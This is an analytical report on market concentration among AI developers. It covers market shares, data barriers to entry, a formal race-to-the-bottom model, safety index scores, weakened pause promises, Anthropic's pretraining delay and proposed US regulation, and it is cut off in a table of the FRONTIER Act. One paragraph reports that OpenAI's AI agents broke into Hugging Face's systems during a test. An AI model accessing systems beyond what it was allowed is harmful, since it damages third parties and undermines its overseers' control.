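The API figures may be biased because Menlo has invested in Anthropic. Another venture capital firm, a16z, has invested in OpenAI, and a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* puts OpenAI's share of enterprise spending at about 56%. Each firm's survey ranks the company it invested in first, but the surveys were also done at different times and may count different kinds of spending.

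Payment records show a more even split. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports on American businesses that use Ramp, which supplies payment cards and expense software. In October 2026, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% paid both. These are shares of customers rather than of spending, which Menlo reports, and the two can differ widely. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from this group, so a few large customers could change the spending shares quickly.

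The rise in API concentration is also recent. According to Menlo Ventures (2025), OpenAI's share of the enterprise market fell from half at the end of 2023 to a quarter by mid-2025, when Anthropic had 32%, Google 20% and Meta 9%. The mid-2025 shares give an index of about 2,130, although they measure usage rather than spending.

The evidence on chatbots is more consistent. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) cites a different tracker that put ChatGPT's share at 46.4% at the end of May, compared with 53.7% of web visits that month in Momentic's figures. ChatGPT's visits in October 2026 were only 2% below the year before, while Gemini's had more than doubled. Momentic leaves out Meta's assistant and several large Chinese ones, so worldwide concentration is probably lower than in its figures.

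### Entry, prices and changes of leader

A high concentration index doesn't necessarily mean weak competition. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed studies of the API market. It uses data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection.

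During 2025, the number of organisations with models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85. Of these, 75 had released open-weight models. The number with closed models, which customers can use only on the developer's terms, stayed at 10 from April onwards. An organisation can release an open-weight model by adapting someone else's, without assembling a pretraining corpus. The 75 open-weight developers are therefore weak evidence that newcomers can obtain enough text, and the lack of new closed developers is a better reason for concern.

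Demirer and colleagues also compared prices by relating the logarithm of each model's price to its benchmark scores, whether it was open, and features such as how much text it could handle at once. Being open lowered the logarithm by about 2, so an open model cost roughly 87% less than a similar closed one (e^−2 ≈ 0.135).

Many customers kept using closed models even though open models were cheaper. Open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Menlo Ventures puts open models at 19% of usage in 2026 but only 4% of spending, so the market looks more concentrated when measured by spending than by usage. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that at most 6.4% of the company's AI-buying customers use open models.

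The leading developer on OpenRouter changed several times in 2025. Anthropic reached 50% of tokens early in the year, Google took the lead with just over 40%, and xAI overtook both after releasing a coding model in late August. The ten most-used models in December accounted for about 60% of use, and none had existed in February. Google's models led in just over half of the twelve types of task that Demirer and colleagues tracked.

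OpenRouter's data probably overstate how easily customers switch models, because the service exists to make switching easy. Its users are mostly start-ups and programmers, and Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that it handles just under 1% of the market. The Azure data cover more established companies but a narrower choice of models. Half of these companies used more than one model by mid-2025, up from a quarter two years earlier, but most of that half still sent over 90% of their requests to a single model.

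The journal version, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, 2026), uses only the OpenRouter data and reaches the same main conclusions. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) likewise finds some competition and falling prices among language models, though it reports significant risks in the structure of AI markets as a whole. Prices have kept falling even as API spending has become more concentrated. Ramp's customers paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and $0.68 later that year.

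### Why concentration could still increase

Korinek and Vipra give four reasons to expect a few firms to pull ahead. The most basic is that a model is expensive to train and comparatively cheap to run. If training costs $1 billion, a developer with 100 million customers needs $10 from each to recover it, while one with 10 million needs $100. The same model can also write code, edit text and answer medical questions, so the largest developers can spread the training cost over many products as well as many customers.

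Spending on computing power for frontier models has grown about threefold a year, according to research that Korinek and Vipra cite. At that rate, matching the leaders would cost roughly 30 times as much after three years. The entrant in the earlier example, which waits four years for an incumbent's old text to lose its value, would therefore need a far more expensive training run to compete with the leaders. Waiting could still benefit an entrant content to match today's models, because a given level of performance keeps getting cheaper.

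Scarce inputs are another reason for market concentration. At the end of 2023, nearly all developers depended on chips from one company, Nvidia, and experienced researchers were hard to hire. Korinek and Vipra count data as a scarce input too, and expect the supply of good public text to run out, which would favour technology companies with data of their own.

The other two reasons concern firms that are already ahead. A popular model's users produce more conversations and ratings, which its developer can use to improve the next version. A developer can also use its best model to write code and run experiments for the next one, before competitors have anything as good. If either effect were strong enough, a small lead would grow until one firm dominated the market.

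Korinek and Vipra's September 2023 draft, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, described a market in which GPT-4 was well ahead of everything else. By November 2024 they found "fierce competition", with prices barely covering the cost of running the models, though they still warned that the market might become concentrated later.

Their figures for the end of 2023 also show how much the index depends on which firms count as competitors. OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft had 30% and Google had 7%. Leaving out smaller firms, the index is about 2,470 if OpenAI and Microsoft are counted as rivals. It rises to about 4,810 if they are counted as one supplier, since Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models.

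Events since 2023 don't fit the argument about user feedback very well. OpenAI had by far the most users then, but it has since lost share in both API sales and chatbots. Using one model to build the next is a newer advantage and may prove stronger. It would help whoever leads now, whether or not they scraped the web early.

### Developers that started late

Several companies founded after websites began to restrict crawling have done well. This is some evidence that early data is not essential, although none of them is a clean test.

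Musk founded xAI in March 2023. Its Grok-2 model ranked third on the leaderboard 17 months later, which Korinek and Vipra take as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can enter. But xAI started just before far more websites began refusing AI crawlers, its crawler was unlikely to be on site owners' block lists, and Common Crawl's old snapshots were available throughout.

xAI had other advantages too, since Musk already owned the social network X, which supplied posts and a way to reach users. Kharazian credits SpaceXAI, the company now behind Grok, with "an immense compute advantage". In October 2026, 6.3% of Ramp's businesses paid SpaceXAI, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. Fortune (2026) reported that Grok's share of chatbot app use rose from 1.6% in January 2025 to 15.2% a year later. Its share of web visits, however, has not exceeded about 4% in any month that Momentic lists.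 xAI's history therefore shows that a rich company with a platform could enter the market in 2023, but it is little evidence of whether a company with neither money nor a platform could enter in 2026.

DeepSeek also began in 2023, with money from a Chinese hedge fund. Its share of OpenRouter's tokens peaked at 20% in mid-2025, but it had only 1% of enterprise use in Menlo's survey that year. Alibaba and Tencent invested in Moonshot, another Chinese developer founded in 2023. Alibaba, which also develops its own Qwen models, is a much older company with a large shopping and cloud business. Like xAI, all three developers could use Common Crawl.

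The Chinese cases are even harder to interpret because the developers may have faced weaker enforcement and because, according to Anthropic, they distilled its models. An American publisher would find it harder to enforce a judgment against a company in Hangzhou than against one in San Francisco. If distillation supplied much of what DeepSeek and Moonshot lacked, their success shows that an entrant can overcome a data disadvantage, but not that it had none.

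Mistral, a French company founded in 2023, had to follow the European Union's opt-out rule from the start. Its share of OpenRouter's tokens stayed between 1% and 10% in 2025. Mistral might have done better with more old text, but it also had less money for computing power than the American leaders, despite investment from Microsoft, Nvidia and others.

Early access to the open web was not enough to keep a company competitive. Inflection AI began in 2022, when it could have crawled almost any site. In March 2024, Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff and paid $650 million for a licence to its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai. Meta had early access to the web and years of posts on Facebook and Instagram, but was late to develop large language models.

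None of the developers named in the market shares above started after 2023. New restrictions on web data may have kept newcomers out, but rising training costs over the same period would explain their absence equally well.

### Spending on data and computing power

Menlo Ventures estimates that companies spent $177 billion on AI in the past year, and that developers earned $1.70 in revenue for every dollar they spent on training. If both figures refer to the same revenue, training cost roughly $100 billion. The licensing deals with known prices total less than 1% of that, even though they cover several years. Most prices are secret, but even if all the deals were worth ten times the known total, they would come to less than 7% of one year's training costs.

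For a company trying to compete with the leaders, computing power is therefore a much larger obstacle than the price of licences. The comparison is less useful for judging what an old archive is worth, because incumbents took web text without paying for it and an entrant cannot buy an equivalent archive at any listed price. The data could be valuable even though incumbents spent little on it.

The experiments on missing text are better evidence of its value, and they found little difference in small models' general ability. *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026) offers a theory of how a small difference might still have a large effect on the market. In this theory, a developer with slightly better AI can set its price just low enough to win customers from its rivals.

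Suppose the leader's model is worth $100 to a customer, its rival's is worth $95, and each costs $10 to run. If the rival charges only its $10 cost, the customer gains $85. If the leader charges just under $15, the customer gains slightly more than $85, so the leader can win the whole market with a model only 5% more valuable.

Real customers differ more than the theory assumes. They want models for different tasks, and many accept a weaker model that costs less, which is why open models keep a sizeable share of use. The theory is most relevant where buyers all want a model for the same task and can easily tell which one does it best. Even a modest benefit from old text could matter in those cases.

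### The dispute over data as a barrier

The legal scholars Geoffrey Manne and Dirk Auer doubt that data is a serious barrier to entry, and a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute in Virginia, expresses the same doubt. The early history of the market supports this view. At the end of 2023, Google had only 7% of spending on generative AI despite its platform data, while OpenAI, which had no comparable platform, was far ahead.

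That example is stronger evidence about platform data than about a grandfathered advantage, because OpenAI had also copied the open web early. It shows that a start-up could beat a company with more data when both had enough, but an entrant today might not.

Radsch's point that layers of data reinforce one another suggests that a rival could find a substitute for any one layer and still be unable to match the combination, but Google's mixed results count against this. Google has the most complete set, so it should be gaining everywhere if the combination were decisive. Its share of API spending fell from 21% to 9% in a year, according to Menlo, while Gemini's share of chatbot visits rose from 5.6% in February 2025 to 24.7% in October 2026. Google has done best where it can put its assistant in front of people. Momentic points out that many people use Gemini through Android phones, the Google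 app and Google's office software, and that some of its web visits come from other Google services. Companies buying through an API can compare models more directly, and fewer of them have chosen Google's.

This pattern suggests that Google's platform helps it more by reaching customers than by supplying training data. Radsch could still be right, because Google might have fallen further without its data, and the two investors' surveys report different shares. But anyone who claims that data layers protect dominant firms should explain why the firm with the most layers lost ground among the customers freest to choose.

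Korinek and Vipra cite the economist Joshua Gans, who argues that training data mainly affects whether a firm can enter a market, while data fed into a model in use has more effect on the cost and quality of what existing firms offer. This helps to reconcile the two sides because, if Gans is right, early web text could keep newcomers out but have little effect on whether Anthropic or OpenAI is ahead.

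### How to isolate the effect of early data

Measuring the effect would require comparing developers with the same computing power, skills and access to customers, but different amounts of old text. Neither Demirer and colleagues nor Korinek and Vipra attempt this. They describe who entered and how the market changed, which cannot show what would have happened if the web had stayed open.

A large developer could test the effect of early data most directly by training two frontier models, identical except that one lacks the pages only its private crawlers saved, and offering both to customers at the same price. Comparing the models' performance would show how much the old text improves a model, and comparing their sales would show how much market share that improvement wins. The small-scale experiments by Fan and colleagues come closest to the performance comparison, but they removed pages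 that anyone can download from Common Crawl.

A court order could provide a natural experiment. If The New York Times persuaded a judge to make OpenAI destroy its archive, researchers could check whether OpenAI's later models fell behind those of developers that kept theirs. They would have to allow for the cost of the case and any customers who left because of the publicity.

Researchers could also compare subjects without waiting for a court. If early web text gives incumbents their lead, the lead should be largest in subjects where many useful sites have closed to scraping, such as news and medicine, and smallest where plenty of material remains open, such as programming. Current spending does not fit that prediction well. In October 2026, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, so Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of this money from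 work with plenty of openly licensed training material. They may still have better private data for programming, including their users' coding sessions, but that data did not come from scraping the web before 2023.

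## Do fewer competitors mean more spending on safety and less racing?

Having fewer competitors does not reliably increase spending on safety or reduce racing. In the best-known model of an AI race, a leader takes more precautions the further it is ahead of the rival that could overtake it. But the developers closest to the front today all copied the web early, so that advantage probably doesn't widen the gaps between them. Established developers get better safety ratings than newer ones, but several have weakened their promises to stop for safety reasons, in some cases by making those promises depend on what their rivals do.

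### A race between two developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winning team's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

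A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − D. The second team therefore compares two options:

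- If it overtakes, it succeeds safely with a probability of just under s − D, so this option is worth just under s − D.
- If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e when the leader's AI is safe and nothing otherwise, which is worth s(1 − e) on average.

The second team stays behind as long as s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it sets s to the smaller of 1 and D/e.

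With e at 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If it chose complete safety, the second team could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.8, which would be worth more to that team than the 0.5 it would get by letting the leader win. Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises the leader's safety level to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%. At a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader can choose complete safety without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

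### More teams and hidden capabilities

Armstrong and colleagues then allow any number of teams, n, whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and µ. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, and a team gains little by cutting precautions, but when µ is small a reckless team can easily beat a more skilled one. The average gap between the top two teams is µ/(n + 1), so it shrinks as more teams join.

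The table shows the chance of disaster that their formulas give when e is 0.5.

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 5 | Five teams, µ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about itself | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

In the model, extra teams usually make a disaster more likely. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the most risk, and they are less likely to win when there are five teams. The model also implies that a disaster is least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

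AI developers know a good deal about one another's released models, which anyone can test, and much less about models still in development. The real race therefore lies somewhere between the cases in the last two rows.

The model assumes that precautions only slow a team down, so no team can win customers by being safer. It also assumes that there is a single prize and that every team is equally hostile to every other. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models developers who choose between safe and unsafe work over many rounds. In short races, unsafe work spread against the common interest only when the risk of disaster was moderate, because developers avoided it when the risk was high enough. In long races, it mattered more whether unsafe developers were likely to get caught.

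The size of the prize may depend on market structure. Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Monoliths* that developers who expect the winner to take most of the market have reason to test too little and under-report risks. Most of them work for Martian, which sells a service that sends each request to a suitable model, and they include no measurements of testing. Their argument is still plausible, and it complicates the case for concentration. There might be little racing in a market that already has a secure leader, but firms that each hope to become that leader might race harder than firms that expect to share the market.

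### Which lead does early data widen?

A grandfathered data advantage gives early firms a lead over late ones but not over each other, and this makes a large difference in the model with known capabilities.

Suppose developers A and B copied the web early, C is a late entrant, and e is 0.5. Their capabilities are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7. A is 0.1 ahead of B, so A's safety level is 0.2. If restrictions on web data reduce C's capability by 0.2, A's safety level stays the same because B is as close as before. Now suppose C starts at 0.9 and B at 0.7. The same restrictions reduce C's capability to 0.7, so A's lead grows from 0.1 to 0.3 and its safety level rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

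The present market looks more like the first case, because the three developers that dominate API spending all started before websites restricted data collection. Keeping newcomers out would not change the race among those three.

Enmity may differ between rivals, in which case the leader's safety level can be no higher than the lowest D/e among them. The closest rival does not always set that limit. If A leads B by 0.2 and B's enmity is 0.25, B limits A's safety level to 0.8. If A also leads C by 0.4 but C's enmity is 1, C lowers the limit to 0.4, and A has to choose that level. Even a late entrant that is well behind can therefore make the leader less careful if it would hate to see the leader win.

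This matters most for rivalry between American and Chinese developers. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's recent training delay. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Early data would widen the American lead over China only if web restrictions held back Chinese developers more than American ones.

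Chinese developers face similar formal limits. China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services require lawfully obtained training data that does not infringe intellectual property, and under a technical standard from February 2024, developers are not supposed to collect pages that a robots.txt file blocks. But American publishers would struggle to enforce their rights in China, and Chinese developers can also use Common Crawl's old snapshots. Restrictions that mainly bind new American companies would remove domestic competitors without increasing the American lead over China, and restrictions on the new text that American incumbents need could reduce that lead.

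Limits on distillation may affect that lead more. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley suggests that new safeguards against distillation have caused Chinese companies to start falling behind, and that this has made the American companies less worried about slowing down. He gives no data for this. If he is right, restricting distillation, a substitute for early data, has widened the lead more than the early data itself has.

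### Profits to spend and profits to lose

A firm with few competitors usually earns more, so it has more money for precautions and more to lose in a disaster. Suppose an extra month of testing costs a developer $100 million in sales and reduces the chance of a company-destroying disaster by one percentage point. The testing pays for itself if the developer expects more than $10 billion in future profits. A developer expecting $2 billion would gain only $20 million, so it would release the model without the extra month.

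Even a very profitable firm counts only its own losses. If the disaster would cost everyone else $1 trillion, reducing its probability by one percentage point is worth $10 billion to society. A monopolist expecting $50 billion in profits would pay at most $500 million for the same reduction.

Banking offers some of the best evidence for this mechanism. Deposit insurance lets American banks borrow cheaply from the public however risky their loans are, so an important reason for them to be cautious is that they would lose a profitable licence if they failed. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that growing competition had made these licences less valuable, which encouraged banks to take more risk. He found that large banks with more market power, measured by their market value relative to the book value of their assets, held more capital to absorb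 losses. They also paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors considered them safer.

Economists still dispute whether less competition makes banks safer. *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and De Nicoló, 2005) pointed out that a bank with little competition can charge more for loans, and that expensive loans push borrowers into riskier projects. The comparison with AI is also loose, because regulators close failed banks, while an AI developer might survive a disaster that mostly harmed other people.

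Lack of money does not seem to limit safety work at the leading developers. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's filing to sell shares to the public. Its cash flow in the first half of the year was $3.9 billion. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and the responsible development of AI.

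Yet Mowshowitz reports that, in the same document, Anthropic told investors it would lose to rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI. He also concludes that the company will slow down substantially only if the rest of the industry does. A company with that much cash can hire more safety researchers at little risk to its position, but slowing down is riskier because a rival can use the time to catch up.

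### When competition rewards safety

Competition can also make firms safer. If customers or staff care about safety, a careless firm loses them to a more careful rival, while a firm without rivals can neglect safety and still keep them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic aims to get AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

Amodei gave an example in his second essay on the subject, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always take more interest in that practice, and customers sometimes have a similar effect. The method works only if recruits have other companies to turn down.

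Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that some recruits will name a practice just to show they fit in. His larger objection is that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and so encourages others to do the same. Anthropic could set a good example from second place. Amodei also heads the company that benefits from his account, and he doesn't count how often a rival changed what it did.

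Studies of English hospitals suggest that the effect of competition on quality depends partly on what customers can see. In the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts from public buyers, who knew their prices and waiting times but had no published figures on deaths. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that hospitals facing more competition shortened their waiting times, but deaths among their heart attack patients rose. In 2006, a reform let patients choose their hospital. Hospitals then competed at fixed prices, and more information about quality was available. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) found that the new competition reduced deaths without raising costs.

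Buyers are starting to get information that lets them compare the safety of AI models. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published a safety index, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index is meant to help people choose between models, and scores them on how reliably they refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, while still answering harmless ones.

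If buyers use the index, developers will have more reason to improve refusals. The hospital studies suggest that developers might then put less effort into precautions the index omits, such as preventing model theft or controlling how their own staff use a model before release. Those precautions mostly protect people other than the customer, so even a well-informed customer may not pay for them.

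### How the developers compare

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most detailed comparison of developers' safety practices. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The highest possible score is 4.3. The table also gives scores from the *AI Safety Index* (2025), although the indicators have changed since then.

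| Developer | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not rated | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not rated | 0.33 |

The three companies with the lowest scores in 2026 all started in 2023. The three with the highest scores are the three largest sellers of API access in Menlo Ventures' survey, in the same order. This appears to support the idea that an established position lets a firm be careful. It also fits Armstrong and colleagues' result that weaker teams take more risk when each team knows only its own capability.

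Other explanations also fit the scores. Careful developers may win more customers, in which case safety increases market share rather than resulting from it. The grades also depend heavily on what companies publish, and large companies have more staff to write reports. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Wealth alone does not determine the ranking, since Google and Meta are much older and larger businesses than Anthropic but score lower.

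The grades vary by subject, in a pattern similar to the hospital example. Anthropic, the highest scorer, got a B+ for sharing information but only a D+ for existential safety, which covers its plans for keeping very powerful AI under control. No company got more than a D+ in that subject. Those grades may be low partly because the problem is harder, but existential safety is also the kind of safety that customers find hardest to judge.

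#### Weaker promises to pause

The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause with a promise to consider pausing, depending on competitors. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if rivals are less cautious. Companies that have since called for a slowdown attach similar conditions, such as simultaneous agreement by developers in several countries.

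This is the clearest evidence of racing, because the companies wrote their rivals' behaviour into their own safety rules. It also shows that having few competitors doesn't by itself prevent racing. By Menlo's figures, API spending became much more concentrated between 2025 and 2026, roughly when the promises weakened. Both could happen in the model because the lead over the nearest rival matters more than the number of firms further back.

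#### Staff, spending and testing time

Developers disclose too little for anyone to compare their safety budgets. When the institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research, only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or areas of work but gave no staff numbers. OpenAI's non-profit foundation has promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with protection against AI risks as a core focus, but that money also covers other causes and is separate from the company's own safety budget. Without figures for several companies over several years, nobody can test whether companies spend more on safety when they have fewer competitors.

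There is a little more evidence on testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, rather than the several months it had allowed for some earlier ones. Pressure from rivals is a likely cause, since OpenAI's share of the enterprise market had fallen sharply over the previous two years. But the company said that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

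Two companies answered a question in the institute's 2026 survey about the longest access they gave outside testers before release. Both chose "more than two weeks", and the next option up was "more than three weeks". OpenAI also told the institute that outside testing finished only after many of its own staff had begun using the model. A longer test would not have reduced any risk from that earlier use.

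### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had chosen to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) and the security protecting its parameters from theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

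Amodei called the delay "very substantial" given how close the leading American companies are in the race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that models how AI could speed up its own development, estimates a much smaller effect. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low.

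The two assessments differ because they measure different things. Six weeks is the delay to the start of one training run, during which Anthropic can continue other research and improve its methods and existing models. If its lead over the next developer were three months, six weeks would be about half of it and three days about 3%. The smaller figure is more relevant to how much time the delay gives researchers before AI becomes dangerous, but it depends on an uncertain model of progress that nobody can yet check.

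Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. If it kept this up as AI took over more of the research, Lifland expects the wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

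Critics thought these steps far too small. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and was using the time for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders cannot rule that out, though moving 100 people to other work would be a large sacrifice just for appearances.

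The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Amodei had also called for laws that would slow Anthropic's competitors, so the rise does not show that investors would welcome a delay by Anthropic alone.

#### What the delay says about market structure

Anthropic had the largest share of API spending and plenty of cash when it decided to wait, which fits the argument from profits. But its founders were already concerned about safety when the company was small and had little market power, so this decision alone doesn't show whether Anthropic waited because of its market position or its founders' concern.

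The delay shows that a developer with close rivals can choose to slow down a little. But if the AI Futures Project's estimate is roughly right, Anthropic gave up very little of its lead by taking this precaution, so the delay is weak evidence of what the company would do if safety required giving up the whole lead.

A serious incident can also force a developer to pause. In July 2026, after a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. Axios reported the pause in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The prisoner's dilemma in the title is a situation in which everyone would be better off slowing down together, but each has reason to keep going.

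Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that earlier, temporary slowdowns at Anthropic were a good first step, but he wanted all the leading developers to slow down predictably and in a way outsiders could verify. Amodei also wants companies in democratic countries to agree to limit the pace of progress, and says some kinds of agreement would need government support because of legal obstacles.

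Having few developers would help most with an agreement to slow down. Only three pairs of companies need to trust each other in a group of three, compared with 435 pairs in a group of thirty. The agreement would also fail if an outsider caught up, so anything that keeps newcomers out, including incumbents' early data, would make it last longer. Chinese developers are already close enough behind to limit how long it could last. The barriers that protected it would equally protect an agreement to raise prices.

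## Are a few large developers easier to regulate?

A government can inspect five developers more thoroughly than fifty, but large developers can resist regulation more effectively. However many developers there are, the government's power over them is limited once someone publishes a capable model that anyone can download. The bills that members of the US Congress proposed in 2026 illustrate all three points.

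### Inspecting five companies or fifty

Regulatory leverage is a government's practical ability to make developers do what it requires, and much of it depends on staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points out that a required check before release has force only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, can keep up with new models. If each check took ten specialists one month and each developer released four major models a year, five developers would keep about 17 specialists busy all year, while fifty would need about 167. The institute thinks that with roughly five frontier developers, the government could run the tests itself, perhaps faster and more independently than private assessors.

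Large developers have the lawyers and security staff to answer a regulator's questions. Informal pressure may also work on them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

Large firms also have more to lose from a penalty, but only if the penalty grows with the firm. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, one of the 2026 bills, set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Anthropic's cash flow averaged about $21.5 million a day in the first half of 2026, so the maximum fine for a single violation would take less than 5% of it. At the same rate, a developer with $50 million in revenue would lose all of it in 50 days. An order that stops a release is a more serious threat to a large developer, because it delays all the income from the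 new model.

A few developers can also reach agreement more easily than many. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to deliberately slow automated AI development.

### When the government needs the company

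A regulator may hesitate to block a model from a company that supplies much of the economy, since doing so would also hurt the company's customers. The regulator may also rely on the company's own engineers to explain the risks. Both problems grow with market share. A government that buys from the same company has another reason to avoid a dispute, although it can also threaten to buy from a competitor.

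A small group of firms can also organise politically more easily than a large one. Suppose a rule costs three developers $100 million each and benefits 100 million people by $4 each. The rule is worth $100 million more than it costs, but each developer has a strong reason to hire lobbyists, while people who gain only $4 have little reason to campaign for it. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation that serves their own interests, which economists call regulatory capture.

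Political spending is cheap for companies of this size. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the investment firm a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates opposed to strict AI rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger rules. That is about 0.015% of the cash Anthropic held in October. Irwin expects far more AI money in the 2028 elections than in the midterms.

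These donations went to opposing sides, so the industry does not have a single political interest. A single dominant developer might face less opposition from companies with comparable resources.

Developers sometimes ask for regulation. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI once called for licences for powerful models, and Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, welcomed that the biggest AI companies now want rules. Their concern may be sincere, but a rule can also raise rivals' costs in the way Salop and Scheffman described. It helps to check whether the rule burdens entrants more than the companies that asked for it.

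### Four proposals for frontier AI

By that check, the FRONTIER Act does well. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. Its duties increase with a developer's size, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents |
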